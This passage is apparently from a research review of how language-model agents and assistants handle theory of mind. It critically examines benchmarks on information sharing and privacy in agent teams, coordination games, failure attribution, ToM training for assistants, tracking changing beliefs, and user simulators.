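YS and colleagues use this scenario to illustrate two common mistakes. The manager asks Finance about the policy, misjudging who knows it even though the directory contains that information. HR reveals in the public channel who is on leave. Avoiding this second mistake required even less theory of mind, because HR's instructions already said not to share the leave. Much of the discretion in this test is therefore a matter of following rules.

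Asking is harder because an agent's objective refers only indirectly to the facts it needs, so the agent has to work out what to ask. The objective also refers indirectly to some of its colleagues' secrets, which may lead the agent to ask for information it shouldn't have.

### Scoring the conversations

The test has four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Disclosure alignment (DA) is the share of an agent's facts that it handled correctly, either by sharing them with the right colleague through the right channel or by keeping them secret.
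- Inquiry alignment (IA) is the share of the facts an agent needed that it requested from the right colleague through the right channel.
- Critical privacy violations (CPV) is the number of serious leaks divided by the number of private facts.
- Efficiency (EFF) measures how early an agent received the facts it needed, based on the median fact.

The overall score is their geometric mean, with the violation rate reversed so that higher is better:

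$$\text{InfoMgmt}=\left[\text{DA}\cdot\text{IA}\cdot(1-\text{CPV})\cdot\text{EFF}\right]^{1/4}$$

A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. An agent that says nothing therefore scores 0 overall because it asks for nothing, even though it never leaks and gets credit for disclosure whenever it keeps a secret.

YS and colleagues ran six models with four scaffolds. The simplest tells agents to pursue their objective. Another has them reason before each message about their progress, which channel to use and possible leaks. A third adds a coach, a separate call to the same model that writes a short note on what the other agents seem to want and believe. The last keeps a running record of what each colleague knows, lacks, wants and thinks about the agent. GPT-5 with a coach had the best result, 0.62.

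| | Disclosure | Inquiry | Violations | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simplest scaffold | 0.751 | 0.216 | 0.081 | 0.981 | 0.526 |
| GPT-5, privacy reasoning | 0.751 | 0.252 | 0.038 | 0.925 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5, coach | 0.776 | 0.288 | 0.055 | 0.986 | 0.621 |
| GPT-5, notes on others' beliefs | 0.767 | 0.278 | 0.076 | 0.992 | 0.605 |
| People, five scenarios | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

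Most of GPT-5's shortfall comes from failed inquiries. If its teams with a coach had asked for everything they needed and kept their other average scores, their score under the formula would be 0.92. In 79.8% of failed inquiries, the agent never asked. It asked the wrong colleague in 10.3% and used the wrong channel in 9.9%. Similarly, o1-preview rarely asked questions in the persuasion game, though it could use the answers when it did.

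However, the low inquiry score probably exaggerates the problem for GPT-5. The model's efficiency of 0.986 means a typical agent had at least half the facts it needed within the first two rounds, mostly because other agents volunteered them. An agent that already has a fact has no reason to ask for it, but the test still counts the missing question as a failed inquiry.

The human scores are better evidence that the models ask too little, although three people in each of five scenarios is a small sample. People asked for far more of what they needed, and they received it more slowly than GPT-5's teams did. The paper's own comparison with people suggests the opposite because it lists the best model's efficiency as 0.45, which doesn't match GPT-5's main results.

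Across the six models, agents got most of the information they would ever get by the fourth round, although conversations averaged about 18 rounds. They asked for and shared what they could think of at the start, then seldom went back to ask for what was missing.

Some scores reflect more basic problems. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B often broke the required output format or addressed messages to names that didn't exist, and their conversations ended after fewer than three rounds on average. With the simplest scaffold, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of any model, at 1.5%, but its teams sent only about four messages per scenario. A low violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents said. The 79.8% figure also appears to combine all six models, including those whose teams hardly spoke.

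### Checking the model judge

GPT-5.2 both wrote the scenarios and judged the transcripts. YS and colleagues gave it a list of every fact, with its owner and sensitivity, and had it decide who disclosed or requested each one, when, and through which channel. Formulas turned these decisions into scores. Using these decisions instead of an overall impression of each conversation leaves less room for the biases that He and colleagues criticised in model judges, and lets people check the judge one decision at a time.

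Two of the researchers reviewed the judge's decisions on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. Accuracy was 99.1% for disclosure and about 93% for inquiry and efficiency, but only 82.1% for privacy violations, where the judge tended to treat the mere mention of a topic as a leak. Since real leaks are fairly rare, false alarms could make up a large share of the violations it reports. Differences of one or two percentage points between scaffolds are therefore too small to rely on. The researchers also saw the judge's decisions first, which may have made them more inclined to agree than if they had scored the transcripts from scratch.

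Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 360 of the transcripts. The two judges' rankings of the model-scaffold combinations had a correlation of 0.92, so GPT-5.2 probably wasn't favouring models from its own developer. Their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

### Does it help to tell agents to think about each other?

Five of the six models got their best overall score with notes on colleagues' beliefs, but the benefit might have come from having organised notes rather than from thinking about colleagues. YS et al. tested this by giving GPT-4o a self-focused version of the notes with the same structure, length limit and update schedule. It replaced the entries about colleagues with the agent's own next actions, obstacles and conversation strategy. Both versions recorded what the agent had shared and what it still needed.

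| GPT-4o | Disclosure | Inquiry | Violations | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy reasoning, no notes | 0.446 | 0.230 | 0.088 | 0.264 | 0.275 |
| Self-focused notes | 0.472 | 0.332 | 0.071 | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| Notes on others' beliefs | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.027 | 0.447 | 0.402 |

Agents with self-focused notes scored 0.054 higher than agents with privacy reasoning alone, and adding notes on others' beliefs raised the score by another 0.073. Without the self-focused notes as a control, readers could easily have credited the whole improvement to theory of mind. Any test of a scaffold meant to help agents model others needs a similar control.

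Recording what colleagues believe improved sharing and privacy, but it was worse than ordinary planning for inquiry, the models' main weakness. Agents with self-focused planning notes asked for more of what they needed, perhaps because writing down their next steps made them notice what was missing.

GPT-4o teams also sent unusually few messages, an average of 11 in about 18 rounds, so notes could have helped just by getting the agents to communicate more. GPT-5 had much less to gain. Compared with privacy reasoning, belief notes raised its overall score by only 0.013, and its violation rate doubled. YS and colleagues did not report the self-focused control for GPT-5, so it is unclear whether notes about others would still help more than notes about oneself in a stronger model.

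*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much a perfect understanding of a teammate would help. It used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and have to prepare and deliver dishes without getting in each other's way.

| Qwen3-8B in Overcooked | Average score |
|---|---|
| No help | 94.7 |
| Told to consider its partner's goals and next actions | 96.4 |
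| Trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
| Trained to predict its partner's reasoning in numerical form | 106.7 |
| Shown its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 |

Showing the model its partner's thoughts raised the score by 23 points. Training it to predict a compressed, numerical version of its partner's reasoning raised the score by 12, while instructing it to think about the partner raised it by less than 2. Understanding the partner therefore mattered, but the model couldn't get much of that understanding from a prompt.

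In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave a similar instruction to groups that couldn't communicate. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the size of the group or what the others had proposed.

Suppose the target is 53 and ten agents each propose 5. The total is 50, which is too low. If every agent then proposes 6, the total is 60, which is too high, and if they all return to 5, the total is 50 again. They would hit the target if three agents moved to 6 while seven stayed at 5, but agents that all reason in the same way will struggle to split up like this.

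Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had its own invented personality, and 200 with personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One measure of coordination was how much three agents' current guesses reveal about the whole group's error in the next round:

$$I_3=I\big((X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t});\,V_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $X_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s guess in round $t$ relative to an equal share of the target, $V_{t+1}$ is the group's error in the next round, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. After correction for bias, $I_3$ was around zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive with the instruction. Agents in the groups with the instruction also differed from each other more consistently.

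But the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the instruction as moving groups from chaotic to stable behaviour, but stability is evidently not enough to solve the task. Riedl also estimated how much the instruction improved success indirectly, by making the agents' contributions more complementary. This indirect effect was small and just short of statistical significance.

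This experiment shows that a prompt can change how a group coordinates, but Riedl did not directly measure whether the agents formed accurate beliefs about each other. Groups of Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning while interpreting feedback that depended on everyone else's guesses.

### Nested knowledge in a simulated house

*EnactToM* puts teams of agents in a simulated house, where a program can tell without a judge whether they succeeded, for example by checking if the fridge is open. It has 300 tasks, mostly for three agents. Some agents can't enter certain rooms, and each can send only a few messages, often only to certain teammates. Each also has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs on.

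The goals combine facts about the house with facts about who knows them. $K_a(\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ knows $\varphi$ because it has seen it or a teammate has told it. If Agent 1 puts a bowl on a table in a room that Agent 0 can't enter, the goal might include:

$$K_0\big(K_1(\text{the bowl is on the table})\big)$$

Agent 0 then has to learn that Agent 1 knows where the bowl is, which is second-order knowledge. The tasks go up to third order. A planning program confirms that some sequence of moves and messages would achieve each goal.

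An agent might also fail because it can't find an object or open a drawer. To rule this out, the researchers ran each candidate task with every secret revealed to every agent and rejected the task if the team still failed. When they left out this control, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) applies two conditions to group decision tasks. An agent with all the facts should answer correctly at least about 80% of the time. Agents with only their own share of the facts should answer correctly no more than about 20% of the time before they talk. The second condition excludes tasks that a team could solve without sharing anything.

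In one *EnactToM* task, a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only Agent 0 knows this, and Agent 0 can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is.

| Turn | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agent 0 searches for objects and tells nobody about cabinet 43. |
| 5 | Agent 1 guesses that the frame belongs on cabinet 40 and tells Agent 2 to put it there. |
| 10 | Agent 2 puts the frame on cabinet 40. |
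| 13 | Agent 1 reports that all the goals are complete. |
| 16 | Agent 0 finally asks Agent 2 to put the frame on cabinet 43, but it is too late. |

Agent 0 only needed to recognise that its teammates lacked the cabinet number and would act without it, which doesn't require reasoning about deeply nested beliefs. The researchers attributed 37 of the 40 failed runs they examined to problems with knowledge or communication like this one. In another failed run, an agent twice tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach and never gave the crucial table number to the teammate it could reach.

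Some of the failure classifications are debatable. A task counts as complete when the house is in the right physical state, and the program tests the knowledge goals separately by asking the agents questions at the end. In one failure, an agent opened the fridge but didn't tell anyone. This left a knowledge goal unmet, but that alone can't have made the team fail the task.

In another case, two agents openly said that their private objectives conflicted with the team's. The researchers counted this as a failure because it gave up a strategic advantage, but someone deploying such agents might well prefer them to disclose the conflict.

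### How large is the gap between knowing and acting?

*EnactToM*'s headline result is that all seven models scored 0.0% for completing hard tasks, while averaging 45.0% on questions about their teammates' knowledge. The 0.0% counts a task as completed only if the team succeeded in all three runs, whereas the 45.0% is an average over single runs. The table gives both measures for task completion and for the knowledge questions, averaged across the seven models.

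| Percent, average of seven models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, average run | 19 | 5 |
| Belief questions correct, average run | 19 | 45 |
| Task completed in all three runs | 6 | 0 |
| Belief questions correct in all three runs | 6 | 16 |

In a like-for-like comparison on hard tasks, the completion rates are 5% and 45%, or 0% and 16% when a team must complete the task three times in a row. The 0% adds little information to the 5%, because a team with a 5% chance of completing a task once would complete it three times in a row only about 1 time in 8,000.

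On standard tasks, there was no gap on average between task completion and accuracy on belief questions. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks in an average run but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% and answered the same share of questions correctly. By contrast, o3 completed 12.5% of the tasks and answered 34.2% of the questions correctly.

How the researchers produced the tasks helps explain the difference. A language model wrote new tasks using old ones as examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that earlier models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The pipeline also kept a task only if the model being tested failed it when secrets were private and succeeded when they were revealed. These steps select for tasks that models fail to complete, but not for tasks where they answer belief questions incorrectly.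 Low completion rates on the hard tasks therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose them.

Selection doesn't explain why belief scores more than doubled from standard to hard tasks. The questions about the hard tasks were probably easier for some reason, and this widened the gap between belief scores and task completion more than the drop in completion did. Each question also specifies a fact and a teammate (e.g. what would Agent 2 report about whether cabinet 31 is open?), while a model that is acting has to notice that the cabinet and Agent 2 matter. As in *SimpleToM*, part of the gap may come from models failing to consider relevant information unless prompted.

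Each set has 150 tasks, but the three-run percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which implies that each model's score comes from only 40 tasks. Three of the seven models also had missing runs, which counted as failures.

*EnactToM* is still good evidence that a model can answer questions about its teammates correctly and fail to act accordingly. Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions on hard tasks correctly but completed 6.7% of the tasks. The paper doesn't reliably show how large this gap is in general, since the gap disappeared with a different selection of tasks. The models tested were current in early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

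Normally, an agent's private information includes facts and restrictions but no advice on how to coordinate. In another experiment, the researchers allowed advice such as whom to ask and whom to tell, and the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents could often carry out a plan for sharing information that they hadn't come up with themselves.

### Finding out which agent was at fault

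When a team fails, its developers want to know what to fix. In the picture frame case, Agent 1 told Agent 2 to put the frame in the wrong place, Agent 2 did so, and Agent 0 could have prevented both mistakes by speaking earlier.

Researchers usually simplify the problem by looking for a single decisive error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this as the earliest error that causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method identifies the step where that error occurs, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

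*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a step accuracy of 46.4% when Claude Opus 5 read the raw record of a failed run. Accuracy rose to 55.2% when the model could explore the record as a graph of which events influenced which. This method identified the responsible agent in 71.2% of cases and came within three steps of the decisive error in 84%. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), longer records usually make the cause more ambiguous, because the error can be further from the point where the failure becomes visible.

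These methods can point a developer to the right part of a record, but looking for one decisive step is a poor way to diagnose failures of theory of mind. Agent 0's mistake was to say nothing, which didn't happen at any particular step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers could extend the usual definition to cover several agents, several steps or a chain of causes, which would fit the picture frame example better.

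Model judges don't solve this problem either. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that judges can attribute the same failure to different causes.

Researchers can also label the mistakes in many records and count them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) does this with MAST, a classification of team failures from UC Berkeley. In its breakdown, misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% of all mistakes, including 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification and 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. The 6.8% is a share of all mistakes, so it doesn't contradict the 79.8% from the workplace scenarios, which is a share of failed inquiries.

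A mistake can be common without causing failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps, one of the mistakes MAST labels, in more than half of its successful runs and more than half of its failed ones. Failing to verify results, in contrast, was strongly associated with failing the task. The audit in *EnactToM* covered only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful teams also withheld facts or wasted messages. Labelling a sample of successful runs the same way would show which of these mistakes matter.

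### Copies, repeated runs and cost

Every team in the workplace scenarios consisted of copies of one model, as did Riedl's groups. Copies may find each other unusually easy to understand, much like the Decrypto programs that shared word embeddings and then failed with human partners. But if one copy doesn't think to ask a question, the others probably won't either, and *Consilience* (2026) warns that discussion between agents can amplify shared errors. A score from a team of copies could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a mixed team would do.

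Testers also learn little about any one agent from the team's result, because an agent that lacks a fact may not have asked for it, or its colleague may not have answered. Testers could separate these two causes by replacing one agent at a time and keeping its colleagues the same.

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested their trained model with unfamiliar partners. The model had practised only with a copy of itself. When paired with GPT-5.4 in Overcooked, it scored 17.3 points more than the untrained version did with the same partner. With a partner from Google's Gemma family, it did at least as well as the untrained version. This suggests that the model learned something more general than how to predict its own copy.

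Results also vary between runs of the same task. In *EnactToM*, Gemini-Pro completed 62.5% of standard tasks at least once in three runs, but only 12.5% all three times. The higher figure is relevant if someone can check the result and start again, but the lower one matters more for a team that has to work unsupervised.

Repeating runs of long conversations takes many model calls. With 160 scenarios of up to 60 turns, one model with one scaffold can require 9,600 calls. The coach and the belief notes each add a call per turn, which raises the maximum to 19,200 for each of those two scaffolds. All four scaffolds together can take 57,600 calls per model, or about 346,000 for six models, excluding the judge's calls. Running everything three times would raise the maximum to more than a million. Many conversations end early, so the actual numbers are lower.

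In *EnactToM*, one run of one task cost about a fifth of a cent with Gemini-Flash and 26 cents with GPT-5.4. At those rates, three runs of all 300 tasks would cost about $2 and $230 respectively. Each run took around 16 minutes, so 900 runs would take ten days one after another, though testers can run many at once. Creating the tasks cost more, about $9.70 for each one kept, because the researchers rejected most candidates. Running every task three times with the secrets revealed would be cheap by comparison, and would show how much of the failure to succeed three times in a row comes from missing information and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

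## Assistants tested with simulated users and paid participants

In one test conversation, a user typed only "slapped a bug off". Four versions of GPT-4o replied, including three that researchers had prompted or trained to improve their theory of mind. Between them, they offered to identify the insect, check for bites, recommend window screens and help clean up. The message seems to come from a set of questions about maths, physics and morality, so the user probably wanted to know whether slapping the bug was wrong, which none of the replies considered.

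An assistant needs theory of mind to infer a goal that the user hasn't stated, to judge what the user already knows, and to recognise when it should ask instead of guessing. A single question could resolve the uncertainty, but an assistant that asks about everything is tiresome, so it also has to judge when it knows enough to answer.

Experimenters can look up what a scripted partner believes and wants, but they can't do this with a real user. Researchers who test assistants therefore either simulate the user or measure something else, such as whether the user completed the task or which reply people preferred.

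### Four ways to raise static scores

The bug conversation comes from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, who tested whether methods that raise scores on static tests also produce better assistants. They chose four methods:

- **Foresee and reflect** is a prompt that tells the model to infer the user's underlying goal, predict follow-up questions, and include whatever would help.
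- **Perspective-taking** is a prompt that tells the model to estimate what the user knows, wants and is missing, then tailor its answer.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on questions and answers about ExploreToM stories, with the main character's name replaced by "I".
- **Reinforcement learning** trains the model on similar stories by rewarding good answers.

They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and the first three to GPT-4o, which they couldn't train by reinforcement learning. They then tested every version in simulated conversations on nine tasks. Seven tasks had a definite goal. Five of these were subjects from ChatBench, in which a user and an assistant work on multiple-choice questions, and the other two were coding and document editing. The remaining two tasks, MentalChat16K and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), involved counselling and emotional support. A model judge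 scored the replies in those two tasks on seven aspects, including empathy, safety and ethics, and average scores ranged from about 5.5 to 8.5.

| | ChatBench, % correct | MentalChat16K, overall | ESC, overall | Ranked first by participants, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.18 | 7.37 | 7.36 | 21.9 |
| with foresee and reflect | 83.43 | 7.58 | 7.54 | 29.1 |
| with perspective-taking | 82.63 | 7.58 | 7.42 | 26.5 |
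| with fine-tuning | 83.31 | 7.40 | 7.47 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.38 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 19.2 |
| with foresee and reflect | 70.98 | 7.39 | 7.50 | 23.8 |
| with perspective-taking | 69.85 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 23.2 |
| with fine-tuning | 69.62 | 7.36 | 7.39 | 22.5 |
| with reinforcement learning | 70.81 | 7.38 | 7.39 | 11.3 |

No method significantly improved any of the goal-oriented tasks. Overall changes on ChatBench ranged from a gain of 0.25 percentage points to a loss of 1.76. The only significant change in a single subject was a 6.6-point fall in physics for the fine-tuned Llama, and with 35 such comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two falls like this. The gain closest to significance was 4.3 points on the moral questions, for GPT-4o with foresee and reflect. The coding and editing tests had only 100 problems each, so they could have missed modest improvements.

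GPT-4o's counselling scores rose slightly but significantly, from 7.37 to 7.58 on MentalChat16K with either prompt. The largest improvement was in listening, from 6.77 to 7.26 with perspective-taking. Llama also improved a little with perspective-taking, but training lowered some of its scores. Its ethics score fell after reinforcement learning, from 5.85 to 5.50 on MentalChat16K and from 5.92 to 5.52 on ESC. Both trained versions also lost about 0.1 points on safety on ESC, but not on MentalChat16K.

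### What the participants preferred

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people and assigned half to the GPT-4o versions and half to the Llama versions. Each person chose a topic they could relate to, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In each round they ranked unlabelled replies from every version, shown in random order. The conversation continued from the reply they ranked first, and every version responded to their next message.

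To measure how far participants agreed, Gong and colleagues used Kendall's W:

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar{R}_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2}{k^3-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of versions and $\bar{R}_j$ is the average rank of version $j$. W is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking, and 0 if the disagreements cancel out so that every version has the same average rank.

W was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions, and neither differed significantly from zero. With 50 people in each group, these values imply an average correlation of about zero between two participants' rankings, so one person's favorite reply would not help predict another's.

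Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for users to notice. However, W measures agreement, so it would also be close to zero if people noticed the differences but wanted different things. The participants' comments give some support to this second explanation. Some wanted the assistant to acknowledge their feelings before giving advice, while others found that long-winded and wanted a short list of things to do.

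The study could also have missed a small shared preference. Gong and colleagues designed it to detect a W of 0.10. With four versions, W would be about 0.10 if, for example, one version had an average rank of 1.9 and the other three each averaged 2.7. A gain of 0.2 points in judged quality would probably produce a weaker preference than that.

Another limitation of the ranking procedure is that no version ever conducted a whole conversation, since each one continued from whichever reply the participant had liked best. If one version asks a good question in the first round but the participant picks another reply, the question is dropped from the conversation. Every version gets to use the answer if the participant picks the question. The study therefore compares single replies within a conversation, and could easily miss the benefits of understanding someone better over time.

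The comments may be more informative than the rankings. Participants complained that models "just jump into solutions" without knowing enough, and one thought they should "ask questions like a computer tech would". Others were annoyed by advice they had already tried. Several felt it was "overkill" for a model to recommend professional help or a crisis line because they had mentioned feeling down. These complaints are about when to ask, what the user knows and what the user wants, which the overall scores don't measure separately.

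### Do static tests fail to predict good assistance?

Gong and colleagues conclude that gains on static tests don't always carry over to interaction. Their results support this for the methods they tested, but they don't show that static scores in general are poor predictors of how good an assistant will be.

Most of the gains on static tests were small, so it's unsurprising that the methods barely improved performance with users. On a version of HiToM, a test of nested beliefs, the three methods raised GPT-4o's score from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%. Llama gained four or five points. On a version of ToMi, which uses Sally-Anne-style stories, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores.

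Reinforcement learning was the exception, raising Llama's score on the ToMi stories by 20 points. Yet that version did not improve significantly on the goal-oriented tasks, lost points on ethics, and was the one participants least often ranked first. This is better evidence for Gong and colleagues' conclusion than any of the GPT-4o results. But it may only show that a model can learn to answer one kind of story question, as Flan-T5-XL did on FANToM. Even when written in the first person, the training material was about who had seen which object in which room. For example, one question was about where "I" expects a character called Liam to look for a letter opener. Such training is unlikely to teach a model how to talk to someone who can't sleep.

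To find out whether static scores predict good assistance, researchers would need to compare many models that weren't trained for the static test. A study by He and colleagues did something similar for games, and found that FANToM scores predicted ratings well, but only slightly better than a general test did. Gong and colleagues' data allow such a comparison for only two models, GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o beat Llama by about 15 points on both sets of stories and by 12 on ChatBench, but the two scored almost the same on counselling. This could mean that story tests don't measure what counselling requires, or that the judge can't tell good counselling from mediocre counselling, and two models are too few to settle which.

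The outcome measures also mix theory of mind with other skills. When a user types out a physics problem in full, the assistant has little to infer about them, and its answer mostly depends on whether it can do the physics. The counselling scores are hard to interpret because the two prompts ask for fuller and more considerate answers as well as for reasoning about the user. Without a control prompt that asks only for fuller and more considerate answers, like the self-focused notes that YS and colleagues used for teams, it isn't clear that thinking about the user caused the improvement.

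Finally, both base models date from 2024. A stronger model might make better use of the same prompts, or it might gain nothing because it already shows the behavior they describe.

### Following a person who changes their mind

An assistant that recommends something the user has already tried may not have kept track of the conversation. Two static tests measure this ability with questions about people whose mental states change over time.

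*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the larger one, DynToM, which has 1,100 stories about pairs of characters, each told in five scenes, and 78,100 multiple-choice questions. In one story, Angela, a hairdresser, worries that her friend Kevin is unhappy at work. When they meet again, Kevin dreads going to work, and Angela has looked up training courses for him. Some questions are about what Angela believes, feels, intends or does in a single scene. Others are about whether and why this changes from one scene to the next, or how it develops over all five.

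| Percent correct | People, one scene | GPT-4o, one scene | People, changes | GPT-4o, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83.8 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 44.5 |
| Emotion | 89.5 | 91.7 | 78.7 | 45.8 |
| Intention | 79.0 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 51.9 |
| Action | 76.7 | 95.1 | 76.3 | 55.6 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people or better on questions about single scenes, but far worse on questions about changes between scenes. It scored 64.0% overall, the highest of the ten models, compared with 77.7% for people. Telling it to reason step by step lowered its score slightly, to 61.1%. Xiao and colleagues found that it often analysed each scene at length without comparing the scenes.

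Part of the difficulty comes from the length of the text. In stories extended to seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered 26% of questions about the change between the third and fourth scenes. When Xiao and colleagues cut everything after the fourth scene, its accuracy rose to 47%. The removed scenes weren't needed to answer these questions, so including them must have made the model do worse.

The answer key is also questionable. GPT-4-Turbo listed each character's mental states, then wrote scenes to match, and the answer options come from that list. In Angela's case, the correct answer is that her emotion changes from concern to "growing concern and worried", and one wrong answer is that it changes to sadness. People disagreed with the key on more than a fifth of the questions, which suggests that some of these distinctions are a matter of wording.

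The second test, DToM-Track, distinguishes more clearly between what someone believes before and after a change. For *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026), a language model wrote conversations in which someone's belief changes at a planned point. In one, Alex wants to book an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings, but learns partway through that it requires 24 hours' notice. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

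| Percent correct | What is believed now? | What was believed before? | When did it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 63.9 | 27.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.3 | 40.9 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 12.1 | 47.2 |

The models could usually identify the new belief and when it appeared, but were barely better than chance at identifying the belief it had replaced. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1%, well below chance, so it must have favoured a particular wrong answer, probably the new belief. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in people, who often give too much weight to the latest information.

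This weakness can matter even though an assistant mostly needs to know what its user believes now, because people act on their beliefs before they correct them. If Alex has already invited friends for tonight, a good assistant would realise that those invitations depended on the old belief and need changing too.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how hard the questions are for people. The conversations mark most changes with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", which probably makes them easier to spot than in real life. All six models are small or old by current standards, as are those in the DynToM study. The results are a reason to test this skill in newer models, but they aren't evidence that today's assistants lack it.

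### Simulated users and their known minds

In DynToM and DToM-Track, the model reads about someone else's conversation. To test it as a participant, researchers usually have it talk to a user simulator, a language model instructed to play the user. The instructions might say that the user wants to return a pair of shoes, has lost the order number and would accept an exchange. The assistant doesn't see these instructions, so it has to work out what the user wants from the simulator's messages.

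This method is appealing because the simulated user's goals are written in a prompt that researchers can read. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave their simulators a goal that was hidden from the assistant but shown to the judges, who could then check whether the assistant had met it. With a real user, the judges would have had to guess the goal or ask.

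But this only works if the simulator follows its instructions. If it is told to insist on a refund but accepts an exchange because the assistant suggests one, the prompt no longer describes what the simulated user wants. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulators on how well they follow such instructions, and explicitly doesn't measure whether they resemble people.

For testing theory of mind, the most serious difference between simulated users and people would be that simulated users reveal too much. If a simulated user gives its goal, order number and preferences in the first message, the assistant doesn't need to infer them or ask about them.

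Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline and a program checks whether it made the right changes to a database. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The table gives the share of customer messages with each feature.

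| Percent of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Polite | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Switching to a new approach | 8.4 | 19.1 |

Simulators tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, while people often began by asking for something like help with a return. Simulators also complained less when things went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

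These counts come from word lists and simple text patterns, so they are approximate. The participants were also role-playing from a written description of a customer's problem, and someone who had really lost money on a flight might have been less patient or less clear. The comparison therefore probably understates some differences between simulators and real customers.

Simulators don't always make an agent look better than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They summarised the mismatch with a calibration error:

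$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-u_i|$$

Here $h_i$ and $u_i$ are the agent's success rates at difficulty level $i$ with human and simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For people in the US, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, but its success rate with people was only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time.

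Some of this error comes from chance in the simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, then used the same success rates in the comparison. If the agent failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it would probably do better in a sixth run with the same simulator. As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with each other on a similar measure and found an average error of 8.1 points, not much below the 9.6 for the best-calibrated simulator.

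The differences between groups of users are harder to dismiss. The tasks' success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so they averaged 50%. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of people who spoke Standard American English, but with only 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average for one group and misleading for another. Success also depended on which model played the user, ranging from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of shop tasks with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

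### Can better simulators close the gap?

Instructing simulators to behave more like people has had limited success. In a search task, *AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Several kinds of prompt changed averages like this, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, which brought some features closer to human behaviour but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

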